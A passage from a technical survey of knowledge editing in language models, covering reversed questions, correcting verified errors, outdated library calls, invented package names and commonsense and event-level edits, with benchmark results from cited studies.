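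Newer models do better on reversed questions. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled the answers to 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested. The paper concludes that models store the fact in both directions, even when they fail to recall it in one. But a multiple-choice question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son lists Tom Cruise among the options, so a model that has only learned who his mother is can choose him without any link from her to him.

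The reversal curse also disappears when the fact is in the prompt. If a model reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" just before the question, it can answer in either direction.

### Which reversed questions have one answer?

A reversed question has a single right answer only if no other subject shares the object. A company has one chief scientist, but thousands of things are in Rome, and Kafka wrote many books besides *The Trial*. If a counterfactual edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a model that answers "What is in Rome?" with "the Colosseum" has made no mistake.

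When many subjects share an object, as many sights share the location Rome, a fair test of an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower there is to ask the model "Is the Eiffel Tower in Rome?" The model should also stop including the tower in lists of sights in Paris, though it need not include it in every list of sights in Rome.

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023) built this distinction into BAKE, their benchmark in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*. For the 4,694 edits whose reversed question has one answer, they use both an open question and a yes/no question. For another 3,184 edits, where several answers would be right, they use only yes/no questions.

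### How editing methods score in reverse

All BAKE edits are counterfactual. One makes Paris the capital of England, so "What is the capital of England?" should now get the answer "Paris". Ma and colleagues count a reversed question as correct if the model finds "Paris" more likely than "London", the lenient two-way comparison that CounterFact also uses. They tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B on the first set of edits, in percent:

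| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Reversed question | Reversed yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.7 | 91.4 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| MEND | 91.1 | 70.3 | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| KN | 46.6 | 45.1 | 12.7 | 36.7 |
| MEMIT | 99.9 | 96.9 | 0.1 | 30.1 |
| ROME | 99.7 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 40.8 |
| BIRD | 99.9 | 96.2 | 0.3 | 42.7 |

Fine-tuning does not use a subject key, yet it still fails on 99.8% of the reversed questions. The ordinary reversal curse is therefore enough to cause the failure, and spreading the change more widely would not necessarily prevent it.

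The benchmark is harder than the OpenAI example in one respect, because Ma and colleagues kept only edits for which the model already believed a competing answer, such as London. An older model may not link Pachocki to any other company, so a small increase in the probability of "OpenAI" might be enough. But on average, the edits to LLaMA-2 left the probability of the desired answer unchanged or lowered it.

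KN, which changes individual neurons linked to a fact, seems to do better on reversed questions, but its scores are not evidence that it taught the model the reversed fact. In GPT-J, it scored 41.1% on reversed questions, more than its 39.0% on the edited prompts. In LLaMA-2, it lowered the probability of the desired answer and only narrowed the gap between that answer's probability and the old answer's.

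The yes/no scores are higher partly because the question "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" contains "Paris", the subject of the edit. The model reads the subject, produces something close to the edited key and receives the new value. Ma and colleagues also give every unedited model a baseline score of zero, but Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, point out that the filter behind this zero applies only to the open questions. They measured yes/no baselines of 31% and 18% in two diffusion models. Some of ROME's 40.8% may therefore come from a tendency to say yes.

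BIRD is Ma and colleagues' own method. It borrows an old observation about word vectors, that Paris minus France roughly equals London minus England, and assumes that a model's internal representations R behave similarly:

R(object) ≈ R(subject) + R(relation)

BIRD adds four distances to the loss L that ROME minimizes when it searches for the new value:

L + α[L₁ + L₂ − β(L₃ + L₄)]

L₁ measures how far the subject plus the relation lies from the new object, and L₂ how far the new object plus the inverse relation lies from the subject. Minimizing them links the subject and the new object in both directions. L₃ and L₄ are the same distances for the old object. They are subtracted, so minimizing the total loss increases them and weakens the old link. α and β are weighting coefficients in the loss.

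Across the four models, BIRD raised ROME's yes/no scores by one to three percentage points and barely changed its scores on open questions. This is expected from BIRD's design, because it stores a different value from ROME's, but still under the key at the subject's last token, which an open reversed question doesn't produce.

In a revised version of the paper, retitled *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Ma and colleagues report that putting the fact in the prompt eases the problem somewhat. This correction lasts only while the fact stays in the prompt.

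### Why protecting other facts limits an edit's reach

ROME protects other subjects by giving their keys only a small share of the change. A reversed question produces the key of the object, here Pachocki, and that key also receives only a small share.

Guo and colleagues measured this share in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, for 1,000 BAKE edits made with ROME. Paraphrases triggered about 0.6 of the change and reversed questions 0.08. On CounterFact, questions about similar subjects triggered 0.03. To the edited matrix, then, a reversed question looks almost as unrelated as a question about someone else. (The exact figures may differ in left-to-right models, because in LLaDA the key also depends on how the relation is worded.)

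Accepting more side effects isn't enough to make an edit work in reverse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on BAKE, the side effects were greater than with ROME (locality scores of 33% and 66%), yet the model still answered almost no reversed questions. The change has to act on Pachocki's key specifically, but then it can also affect the answer to "Where was Jakub Pachocki born?"

### Aliases and descriptions

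A question can also leave out the subject's name without reversing the fact. "Who is the chief scientist of the company that makes ChatGPT?" is about the fact the operator corrected, but it contains "ChatGPT" instead of "OpenAI". The edit therefore works only if the description produces a key similar to the one for "OpenAI". If the model identifies the company in a layer above the edited one, the correction may come too early to take effect.

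Sometimes the model can't tell who the question is about. Suppose an operator corrects Daphne Barrington's birthplace in the model that learned about her with the name first. However good the edit, the model would probably still answer "Where was the director of 'A Journey Through Time' born?" incorrectly, because it never produced the right name from a description. GPT-4's trouble naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son suggests that the same can happen with real people.

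Short aliases are easier to handle. An operator can list "UK", "Britain" and "United Kingdom" as three subjects with the same new prime minister, and MEMIT can store all three keys in one batch. But no list can cover every description of a subject.

### Editing both directions

The obvious remedy is a second edit with Pachocki as the subject and OpenAI as the object. This edit is made like any other, and there is some reason to think it is necessary. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* found that even models that answered in both directions represented the forward and reversed versions of a fact very differently, as if they had stored two facts.

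Guo and colleagues tested two-way edits on BAKE in the diffusion models LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. For the reverse edit, they masked the subject and recorded the key at the new object. A further version hid different parts of the relation's wording and looked for one value per direction that worked for all these variants, so that the edit would depend less on the exact phrasing. The scores, in percent, again come from two-way comparisons:

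| Model | Edit | Paraphrases | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | None | – | 22.4 |
| LLaDA-8B | Forward only | 73.0 | 22.5 |
| LLaDA-8B | Both directions | 65.5 | 42.0 |
| LLaDA-8B | Both directions, varied wording | 84.6 | 63.2 |
| Dream-7B | None | – | 20.3 |
| Dream-7B | Forward only | 88.4 | 20.1 |
| Dream-7B | Both directions | 87.5 | 73.0 |
| Dream-7B | Both directions, varied wording | 96.3 | 83.6 |

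Forward edits did not improve accuracy on reversed questions, but two-way edits improved it greatly. In LLaDA, plain two-way edits lowered accuracy on paraphrases by 7.5 percentage points, though varying the wording more than made up for this loss. LLaDA still failed more than a third of the reversed questions under this lenient scoring.

The second edit doubles the number of changes to the weights. It could also damage the model's knowledge of other facts about Pachocki, just as the first edit could damage its knowledge of other facts about OpenAI. Guo and colleagues' locality scores don't measure this risk because they come from forward edits on CounterFact.

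The problem gets worse when many subjects share an object. If an operator corrects the workplace of 100 people to Paris and also adds the reverse of each edit, all 100 reverse edits use the key for Paris. They must then all be stored in one value, like the 100 facts about John Smith in Dong and colleagues' tests. Reverse edits are therefore best kept for relations in which each object belongs to one subject, which are also the relations whose reversed question has a single answer.

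Two edits may still leave the outdated belief in place. The question "Of which company is Ilya Sutskever the chief scientist?" produces neither of the edited keys, so the model can still answer "OpenAI". The operator would need a third edit, and would have to decide what the model should say instead. BAKE doesn't test this, since its reversed questions all start from the new object.

A model whose training taught it to connect the two directions might need only one edit. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with 206 million parameters on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half the families, they left out who was whose father or mother, which the models could infer from the other relations. Every model trained with little weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, failed on the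 missing facts, but some models trained with more got nearly all of them right.

In a successful model, Kim and colleagues could represent each relation r as a matrix M that gives a score to a subject vector s and an object vector o. Because

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs

the transposed matrix represents the inverse relation, and the same numbers serve both directions. They report that an edit to one fact then carried over to its reverse. In models without this structure it didn't, even when the direct edit worked.

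It is unclear whether this would happen in a large model trained on ordinary text. For half of the invented families, the training text stated every relation in both directions, which real text rarely does. Members of each family also shared a middle and last name, as in "Emily Scott Wall" and "Julian Scott Wall", so a reversed question still contained part of the edited subject's name, whereas "Jakub Pachocki" contains no part of "OpenAI".

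## Is fixing a model's own error harder than inserting a false fact?

The answer depends on how the edited model is questioned. When Yang and colleagues let models answer freely, most methods succeeded less often at correcting a model's own errors than at inserting false facts. On reworded questions, corrections succeeded slightly more often than insertions. The study's much larger drop in success, from about 96% to 38.5%, comes from stricter scoring.

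### Why researchers insert false facts

If a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome after an edit, the edit almost certainly caused the change, whereas a model that places it in Paris may have done so before the edit. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact in 2022 from false facts, to which a model gives a low probability before the edit. Such edits are also easy to produce, because researchers can swap the object of any true fact for another of the same kind without finding out what each model gets wrong.

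A counterfactual edit usually replaces an answer that the model knows well. With a real error, the operator often can't tell what the edit has to replace. The model may have no firm answer. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama-3-8B, which named "Vincenzo" as the founder of Fiat instead of Giovanni Agnelli, in what looks like a guess at an Italian name. In other cases the model firmly holds a wrong answer, as when a model with an old cutoff names Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister. The model may also answer correctly when the question is worded differently, in which case the fact is already in the weights and the edit only has to make one more prompt lead to it.

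*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* shows how a model's old answer works against an edit. The researchers ran 10,000 prompts through LLaMA-7B and tracked the old and new answers through its layers. In the lower layers, the old answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, while the new one hardly moved. Both rose in the middle layers. In the higher layers, the old answer gained probability and the new one fell back. MEMIT changes only the lower layers. The paper's method, JEEP, also changes feed-forward matrices in the higher layers, which raised the score on paraphrases from 80.6% to 85.4% after 10,000 false facts were inserted. An edit could be easier when the model is only guessing, because it may have no strong old answer to promote, but the study didn't test this.

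The researchers also tried JEEP on true facts from ZsRE. These are the results for 10,000 edits to LLaMA-7B, in percent. MALMEN is a learned editor that builds on MEND.

| Method | True facts: edited prompts | True facts: paraphrases | False facts: edited prompts | False facts: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.6 | 42.6 | 12.9 | 16.0 |
| MALMEN | 90.1 | 84.6 | 96.0 | 55.3 |
| MEMIT | 95.1 | 89.5 | 98.4 | 80.6 |
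| JEEP | 96.0 | 93.2 | 99.8 | 85.4 |

The paper calls false facts the more challenging case, yet all three methods score higher on false facts than on true ones when tested on the edited prompts. This is probably because the paper scores true facts token by token, but false facts only by a more lenient comparison between the new answer and the old one. The results on paraphrases fit the paper's view better, since false facts score lower there despite the lenient rule. But true facts had an advantage, because the unedited model already predicted more than 40% of the tokens in their answers.

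### Errors verified for each model

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, HalluEditBench, from errors verified separately for each model. In September 2024 they took 143,557 triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, covering 26 topics in nine domains, including geography and health. They dropped every question with more than one right answer, such as which country has diplomatic relations with Canada. They put the rest to three models and kept the questions that each one got wrong. This left 12,619 verified errors for Llama-2-7B, 13,210 for Llama-3-8B and 14,366 for Mistral-7B. The benchmark uses about 2,000 per model. The models always chose the most probable token, however low its probability, so a verified error could be a guess or a firm belief.

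The seven methods tested were ROME, MEMIT, LoRA, GRACE, a prompt containing the new fact, and two ways of fine-tuning a single layer, FT-L and FT-M. FT-L limits how much the weights can change, and FT-M trains only on the words of the answer.

To show why verification matters, they first ran five of the methods on three older datasets that don't check what the model knew before. The figures are the accuracy of Llama-2-7B in percent:

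| Method | WikiData-recent | ZsRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 47.4 | 37.5 | 61.4 |
| FT-L | 56.3 | 53.8 | 66.7 |
| MEMIT | 97.1 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| ROME | 97.4 | 96.9 | 95.9 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

FT-L scored 66.7% on WikiBio, but the model scored 61.4% without any edit. On verified errors, the unedited model scores zero. FT-M reached only about 60% on these errors with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and MEMIT's efficacy dropped similarly. Across the three models, efficacy generally rose in the order FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, prompt, GRACE.

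However, prior knowledge can't explain FT-M's drop, because a method that scores 100% on WikiBio has also corrected everything the model got wrong before the edit. The cause must be the new questions or the scoring.

The other four measures gave mostly poor results:

- **Generalization.** The researchers reworded each question, reversed it, offered four possible answers or asked for a yes or no. Unedited models already got some of these right, so whether an error appears depends on how the user asks. (Guessing explains part of this, since a random choice is right for half of the yes/no questions.) Only the prompt improved the scores clearly. GRACE had the highest efficacy but lowered the scores for every question type.
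- **Portability.** Unedited models also answered some questions of two to six steps correctly. The prompt improved on this marginally, and the other methods mostly made it worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the answers to the longer questions. A wrong first step can also lead to the right end: a model that believes in an Italian called Vincenzo will still name Rome as the capital of the founder's country.
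- **Locality.** The questions here concern the edited subject itself, such as the capital of Trinidad and Tobago after an edit about its highest point. They can therefore reveal damage that CounterFact misses. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, fewer than 40% of the answers stayed the same with any method except FT-M and the prompt. Not every change is damage to the weights, because the prompt leaves them alone and still changed about 40% of the answers in Llama-3-8B.
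- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model up to ten times that its answer was wrong and asked it each time to confirm the corrected fact. Llama-2-7B soon stopped confirming it, whichever method they had used. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B mostly held on to corrections made with ROME and MEMIT.

Scores also varied by domain. With the prompt, Llama-3-8B kept nearly 80% of its other answers about places but only about 50% of those about art. Scores varied as much by model. With FT-L, Llama-2-7B kept about 60% of its other answers about business, while Mistral-7B kept almost none.

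### Which parts of the scoring cause the drop?

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions, from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, three collections that researchers commonly use to test question answering. They edited three models, each only on the questions it had answered wrongly, which numbered between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

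The six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of Llama-2-7B's errors, but their rates varied widely. FT-M corrected 61.1%, ROME 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2%, MEND 33.3%, WISE 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%. Under the older way of scoring, all six scored above 92% on the same questions.

To find out why, they took 3,000 of the questions and changed the evaluation of Llama-3-8B step by step. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are percentages:

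| Evaluation | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older evaluation | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A language model judges the answer as right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The edited model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

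For every method except GRACE, the largest drop came when the model had to end its answer by itself, though the size of each drop depends partly on the order of the changes. Without the instruction, this step alone took FT-M from 100% to 20.2%. Some of the resulting failures are not false beliefs. After an edit about the first Nobel Prize in physics, a model wrote the correct name, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", over and over because the edit had damaged its ability to end its answer.

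GRACE fails here because even a short instruction before the question moves the vector away from the stored key. Huang and colleagues ranked GRACE first on efficacy, but they tested efficacy with the same questions they had used to find the errors.

Real corrections also accumulate. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections one after another with ROME or MEMIT, none of the three models answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. With FT-M, the models answered between 22.9% and 53.1% correctly, but almost all of Llama-3-8B's answers to unrelated questions changed.

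### Outdated function calls

Code models make errors that an operator can check automatically. Software libraries replace old functions with new ones and later remove the old ones. PyTorch, a machine learning library, has replaced `torch.svd()` with `torch.linalg.svd()`, but a model trained on years of old code may still write the old call. In one earlier test, 37.4% of the library calls that GPT-3.5 suggested were outdated.

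Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, collected 65,596 functions from public code that use a call that replaced an older one. They had three small code models continue each function from the line before the new call, and kept a prompt only if the model wrote the old call all three times. This left 1,401 verified errors for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 905 for CodeGemma-2B and 1,072 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. The unedited models still wrote the new call in 1.0% to 3.3% of these cases because their output varied a little between runs.

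They tested ten editing methods and then developed one of their own, AdaLoRA-L. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the right call after an edit, in percent:

| Method | Edited prompt | Same code, rewritten | Different code, same call | Unrelated calls unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| ROME | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 43.8 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 91.4 |
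| AlphaEdit | 7.1 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 85.2 |
| GRACE | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 99.2 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 88.1 |

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit barely work here. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a clear subject, since many different pieces of code can lead to the same call and no single key represents it. AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that makes larger changes in the layers that matter most, corrected almost every edited prompt but changed half of the unrelated calls. AdaLoRA-L leaves out the layers that matter for all calls and edits only those that matter for the call being corrected.

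On HumanEval, a set of general programming tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 46.9% before editing, 36.6% after AdaLoRA and 46.3% after AdaLoRA-L. But a correct call needs more than the right function name. In different code, the whole line matched the original in only 21.4% of the AdaLoRA-L cases, although some of the lines that didn't match may still run.

A program can find the old call in the output, replace it and let the model continue from there. This works better on different code (97.2%) and hardly affects unrelated calls, but it takes about twice as long per completion and is less likely to produce the right arguments.

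Almost all of the old calls were outdated before the models' training cutoffs, so the training data probably included both versions. If so, the models' errors come more from having learned the old code than from lacking the new version. Only DeepSeek-Coder had calls that became outdated after its cutoff, and there were six of them. Edits to these worked about as well as edits to the rest, except for slightly lower scores in different code.

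### Invented package names

Programmers install packages (ready-made pieces of software) by name from public registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names and publish malicious code under it, and anyone who then follows the model's advice installs that code.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, studied DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they asked each model five times for suitable packages and checked the names against PyPI. They kept a task only if more than half the answers contained an invented name, which left 609 to 1,134 tasks per model. The baseline rates below are high because of this selection and don't describe ordinary use.

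This repair has no single object to insert, since many packages may suit a task and the model only has to stop inventing names. The method, BOUND, looks for the five weight matrices that most affect the model's preference between real and invented names, and applies LoRA to them. Training rewards the real packages from the model's earlier answers, penalizes the invented ones and discourages changes to other predictions. Liu and colleagues edited with 50 tasks at a time and tested on those tasks and on new ones. Averaged over the three models, the results in percent were:

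| Tasks | | Answers with an invented name | Invented names among all names | Answers with a real package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Before | 85.0 | 44.6 | 80.1 |
| Edited | After | 20.5 | 9.0 | 85.3 |
| New | Before | 85.7 | 44.2 | 80.5 |
| New | After | 31.1 | 15.3 | 82.3 |

The last column matters because a model can avoid inventing packages by naming none. On the edited tasks, ROME reduced the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that named an invented package from 83.2% to 15.9%, but only 1.1% of the answers named a real one. Fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 named almost no packages when the researchers asked for installation commands instead of recommendations.

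BOUND's effect carried over to such commands, where the share of invented names fell from 33% to 22%. In complete programs, the share fell only from 26% to 23%. General programming performance changed little, with the share of HumanEval tasks solved at the first attempt changing by between −1.4 and +0.6 percentage points.

A "real" package in these figures is one that exists, whether or not it suits the task. Nearly a third of the answers to new tasks still contained an invented name, so an operator would have to check every name against the registry before installing anything.

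### Harder, or measured more strictly?

The best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who scored false facts, true facts and verified errors in both the old and the new way. Averaging their results over three models, without GRACE and WISE, which fail almost completely under the stricter scoring, gives these percentages:

| Edits | Edited question, older scoring | Edited question, free answer | Reworded question, free answer |
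|---|---|---|---|
| False facts (CounterFact) | 98 | 78 | 42 |
| True facts, not verified as errors (ZsRE) | 95 | 64 | 59 |
| Verified errors (QAEdit) | 94 | 56 | 49 |

Under the older scoring, all three kinds of edit look equally easy. All three do worse under stricter scoring, which also reveals a gap of about 22 percentage points between false facts and verified errors. The gap appears for every combination of method and model except MEND on Mistral-7B.

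The truth of the new answer may have little to do with this gap. CounterFact's answers are mostly single words such as "Paris", while QAEdit requires full names, dates and other longer answers, which give a model more chances to go wrong. Results on ZsRE also suggest that truth matters little, because its true facts score below CounterFact even though models already know some of them. Errors in finding the subject of a question could harm ROME and MEMIT on QAEdit, but FT-M needs no subject, and its score in Llama-3-8B also fell clearly, from 92% on CounterFact to 56% on QAEdit.

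Corrections of verified errors carry over to reworded questions better than inserted false facts do. Perhaps a model given a false fact returns more easily to its old, true answer when the wording changes, as the layer-by-layer results for JEEP would suggest. But CounterFact's rewordings often begin with an unrelated sentence, which makes them harder than the plain paraphrases in QAEdit. Huang and colleagues also found that a model that gets one wording of a question wrong before the edit may already answer another wording correctly.

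None of these studies ran a fair test, which would start from one set of verified errors. Researchers would change half of them to the right answer and the other half to a different wrong answer of the same kind and length, then score both halves on what the model writes freely.

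## Which kinds of belief can an edit change?

Almost all the edits described so far replace one fact about a named person, place or company, such as who OpenAI's chief scientist is. Models also hold other kinds of false beliefs, such as that a tree can kick a ball or that lightning never strikes the same place twice. Locate-then-edit methods work best on single facts, and even then the result depends on how well known the fact is.

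### Well-known and obscure facts

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested whether popular facts are harder to edit in Llama-2. They measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject has in Wikidata, and the number of two-step paths between the subject and object in Wikidata. They grouped CounterFact edits by each measure and applied them with ROME and MEMIT.

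When the prompt used the exact wording of the edit, success stayed high and fell only slightly as popularity rose, but on paraphrases it fell much further. With ROME, paraphrase accuracy fell to about 14 points below the average when popularity was measured by page views, 21 points by links and 9 points by paths. With MEMIT, the gaps were 11, 13 and 7 points. An edit can therefore overwrite the answer to one question about a famous subject, but the old answer is more likely to survive in other wordings. Perhaps more prompts lead to a famous fact because the model learned it from many different sentences.

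Editing benchmarks mostly contain obscure subjects. Many subjects in CounterFact and ZsRE have between 100 and 1,000 page views a month, while the question sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions contain more subjects with 10,000 to 100,000. Before editing, Llama-2-7B gave the answer that the edit was meant to replace on only 31.8% of the CounterFact prompts, and on 57.0% when the prompt included instructions and examples. Counterfactual edits therefore replace a firmly held answer less often than their design suggests, and their success rates may overstate how well editing works on facts that people ask about.

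Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, looked at probabilities instead of popularity. For each edit they compared two quantities:

perplexingness = −log P(new object | subject, relation) before the edit

ineffectiveness = −log P(new object | subject, relation) after the edit

The first is high if the model finds the new fact very unlikely, and the second is high if the edit fails. These are the correlations between them for 2,000 CounterFact edits per model:

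| Model | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

All the correlations are statistically significant, but those for ROME and MEMIT in GPT-J, the largest of the three models, explain less than 1% of the variation. The probability of the old answer did not correlate significantly with the result. This is compatible with the Llama-2 findings, because Ge and colleagues tested only the edited prompt, where popularity matters little.

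Entrenched facts also resist corrections in the prompt. *LMEnt* (2025) placed false statements such as "The capital of France is Rome" before a question and tested versions of a model saved at different points in training. After about one pass through the training data, the model became resistant to changing its answer when the subject and answer had often appeared together in that data.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined individual edits by hand after further fine-tuning and found that those that disappeared tended to involve rarer terms, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. The model often gave a more common word with a similar meaning instead of returning to its original answer. An operator who fine-tunes a model after editing it should therefore test the corrections again.

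Removing a fact about a popular subject may also do more damage than removing one about an obscure subject. *The Curse of Popularity* (2024) reports catastrophic side effects from such deletions, though in models trained on artificial networks of facts.

### Commonsense statements

Locate-then-edit methods suit a fact like "The chief scientist of OpenAI is Jakub Pachocki" because the last token of "OpenAI" provides a key and the fact has one object. They are less suited to "Soil absorbs oil" because soil absorbs many things, and whether the statement is plausible depends on the verb and the object as much as on the subject.

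In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) had models judge whole statements as true or false. They used the PEP3k and 20Q datasets and tested GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, which were already small models for 2023. Without training on the task, GPT-2 XL got about 51% right, close to guessing, and causal tracing showed no clear pattern. After training, it got 77% right on PEP3k, and tracing identified particular tokens and layers.

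They then used MEMIT to correct the remaining errors, storing the edit at the last token of the subject, the verb or the object. The choice matters because the model reads from left to right. At "soil", the key is the same for "Soil absorbs oil" and "Soil absorbs fire". At "absorbs" it also reflects the subject, and at "oil" it reflects the whole statement. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL in percent, for settings chosen on separate data:

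| Method | PEP3k: errors corrected | PEP3k: right answers lost | 20Q: errors corrected | 20Q: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit at subject | 77.2 | 13.0 | 65.7 | 6.9 |
| Edit at verb | 88.3 | 7.0 | 35.9 | 7.1 |
| Edit at object | 72.8 | 9.0 | 76.6 | 8.2 |
| Fine-tuning, stopped early | 50.8 | 9.8 | 31.0 | 7.8 |
| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 98.9 | 55.3 | 88.6 | 65.0 |

The best position to edit was the verb on PEP3k and the object on 20Q, so an operator has to find it by trial. Fine-tuning for a fixed length corrected the most errors but made more than half of the right answers wrong.

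The edits also carried over poorly to synonyms of the word where they were stored. On PEP3k, when a synonym replaced the subject ("Dirt absorbs oil"), an edit at the subject raised accuracy only from 21% to 28%, while an edit at the verb raised it to 57%. When a synonym replaced the verb, accuracy was 34% after an edit at the verb and 57% after an edit at the subject. This is expected from the key mechanism, because replacing the word changes the key.

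Editing a judgment hardly changed whether the model accepted the reasons behind it. Gupta and colleagues asked about supporting statements such as "Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil". On PEP3k, the model accepted 31% of them before the edits and 31% to 36% afterwards. On 20Q, it accepted 39% before and 38% to 42% afterwards. Fine-tuning scored higher on PEP3k, at 56% to 62%, but the right answer to these questions is always "true", so a general tendency to answer "true" would also raise the score.

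Commonsense knowledge expressed in free text may be even harder to locate. Salehoof and colleagues report that the developers of DEM, an editing method, found it spread over both feed-forward and attention layers. DEM therefore selects layers anew for each edit and changes both their feed-forward and attention parts.

### Events that change several facts

The British election of July 2024 changed the prime minister, the chancellor and many other facts at once. An operator who edits triples has to work out which facts changed before making the edits.

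*Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called ELKEN, in which each edit is a description of an event. In one invented event, the footballer Lionel Messi moves from Inter Miami to Inter Milan. The model should then update its answers about his club and league. If asked who captains Inter Miami, it should answer "unknown" instead of naming Messi, because the description doesn't mention a new captain. An edit written as a subject-relation-object triple would have no real object to insert for the captain.

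Peng and colleagues left out locate-then-edit methods because these are built for triples. They fine-tuned all the weights of three models on the event descriptions, and compared this with placing the right description in the prompt. The results for factual questions, in percent, count an event as fully correct only if the model answers every question about it correctly:

| Model | Fine-tuning: questions | Fine-tuning: full events | Prompt: questions | Prompt: full events |
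|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2.3 | 0.0 | 49.9 | 17.1 |
| TULU 2 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 63.8 | 30.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 | 0.2 | 64.5 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 73.5 | 39.0 |

Fine-tuning on a description probably teaches a model to repeat the description more than to use it to answer other questions. The prompt works much better but is far from reliable. Even GPT-4 got everything right for only 39% of the events, and it changed 43% of its answers to questions the event did not affect. Models were also worse at answering "unknown" than at giving a new name. With the prompt, Mistral 7B answered 50% of questions correctly when the answer was "unknown" and 74% when it was a specific entity.

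ELKEN also includes questions about likely consequences, such as whether Inter Milan's ticket revenue will rise. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only ELKEN's factual questions, on the grounds that such predictions depend on more than the event itself.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, did test ROME and MEMIT on events, by splitting each description into triples. They also explain why a single triple can be too little information. Suppose an edit places London near Tokyo. Either London is now in Japan or Tokyo is now in the United Kingdom, and the edit alone doesn't settle which. The answer depends on what they call the deduction anchor, the set of old beliefs that stay fixed during the edit. If A is the anchor and E the edit, the new beliefs should include everything that follows from the two together:

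B(A ∪ E)

If the anchor is empty, the edit doesn't imply anything about which country London is in. If the anchor contains every old belief that the edit alone doesn't contradict, and we assume that neighboring cities share a country, it follows that London is in both countries. A description of what happened makes clear which old beliefs should stay.

Liu and colleagues turned CounterFact edits into event descriptions and tested Llama-2-7B-chat. An automatic scorer rated from 0 to 1 how well the model's answers agreed with the event and how natural they sounded:

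| Method | Agreement, 1 event | Naturalness, 1 event | Agreement, 10 events | Naturalness, 10 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.347 | 0.833 | 0.349 | 0.845 |
| ROME | 0.344 | 0.655 | 0.336 | 0.574 |
| MEMIT | 0.342 | 0.630 | 0.340 | 0.546 |
| GRACE | 0.441 | 0.690 | 0.443 | 0.673 |
| Self-Edit | 0.523 | 0.816 | 0.519 | 0.817 |
| Event in prompt | 0.739 | 0.898 | 0.662 | 0.910 |

ROME and MEMIT did not improve agreement and made the text worse, often by repeating words from the event. One likely cause is that triples from the same event often share a subject and therefore a key, as with the 100 facts about John Smith.

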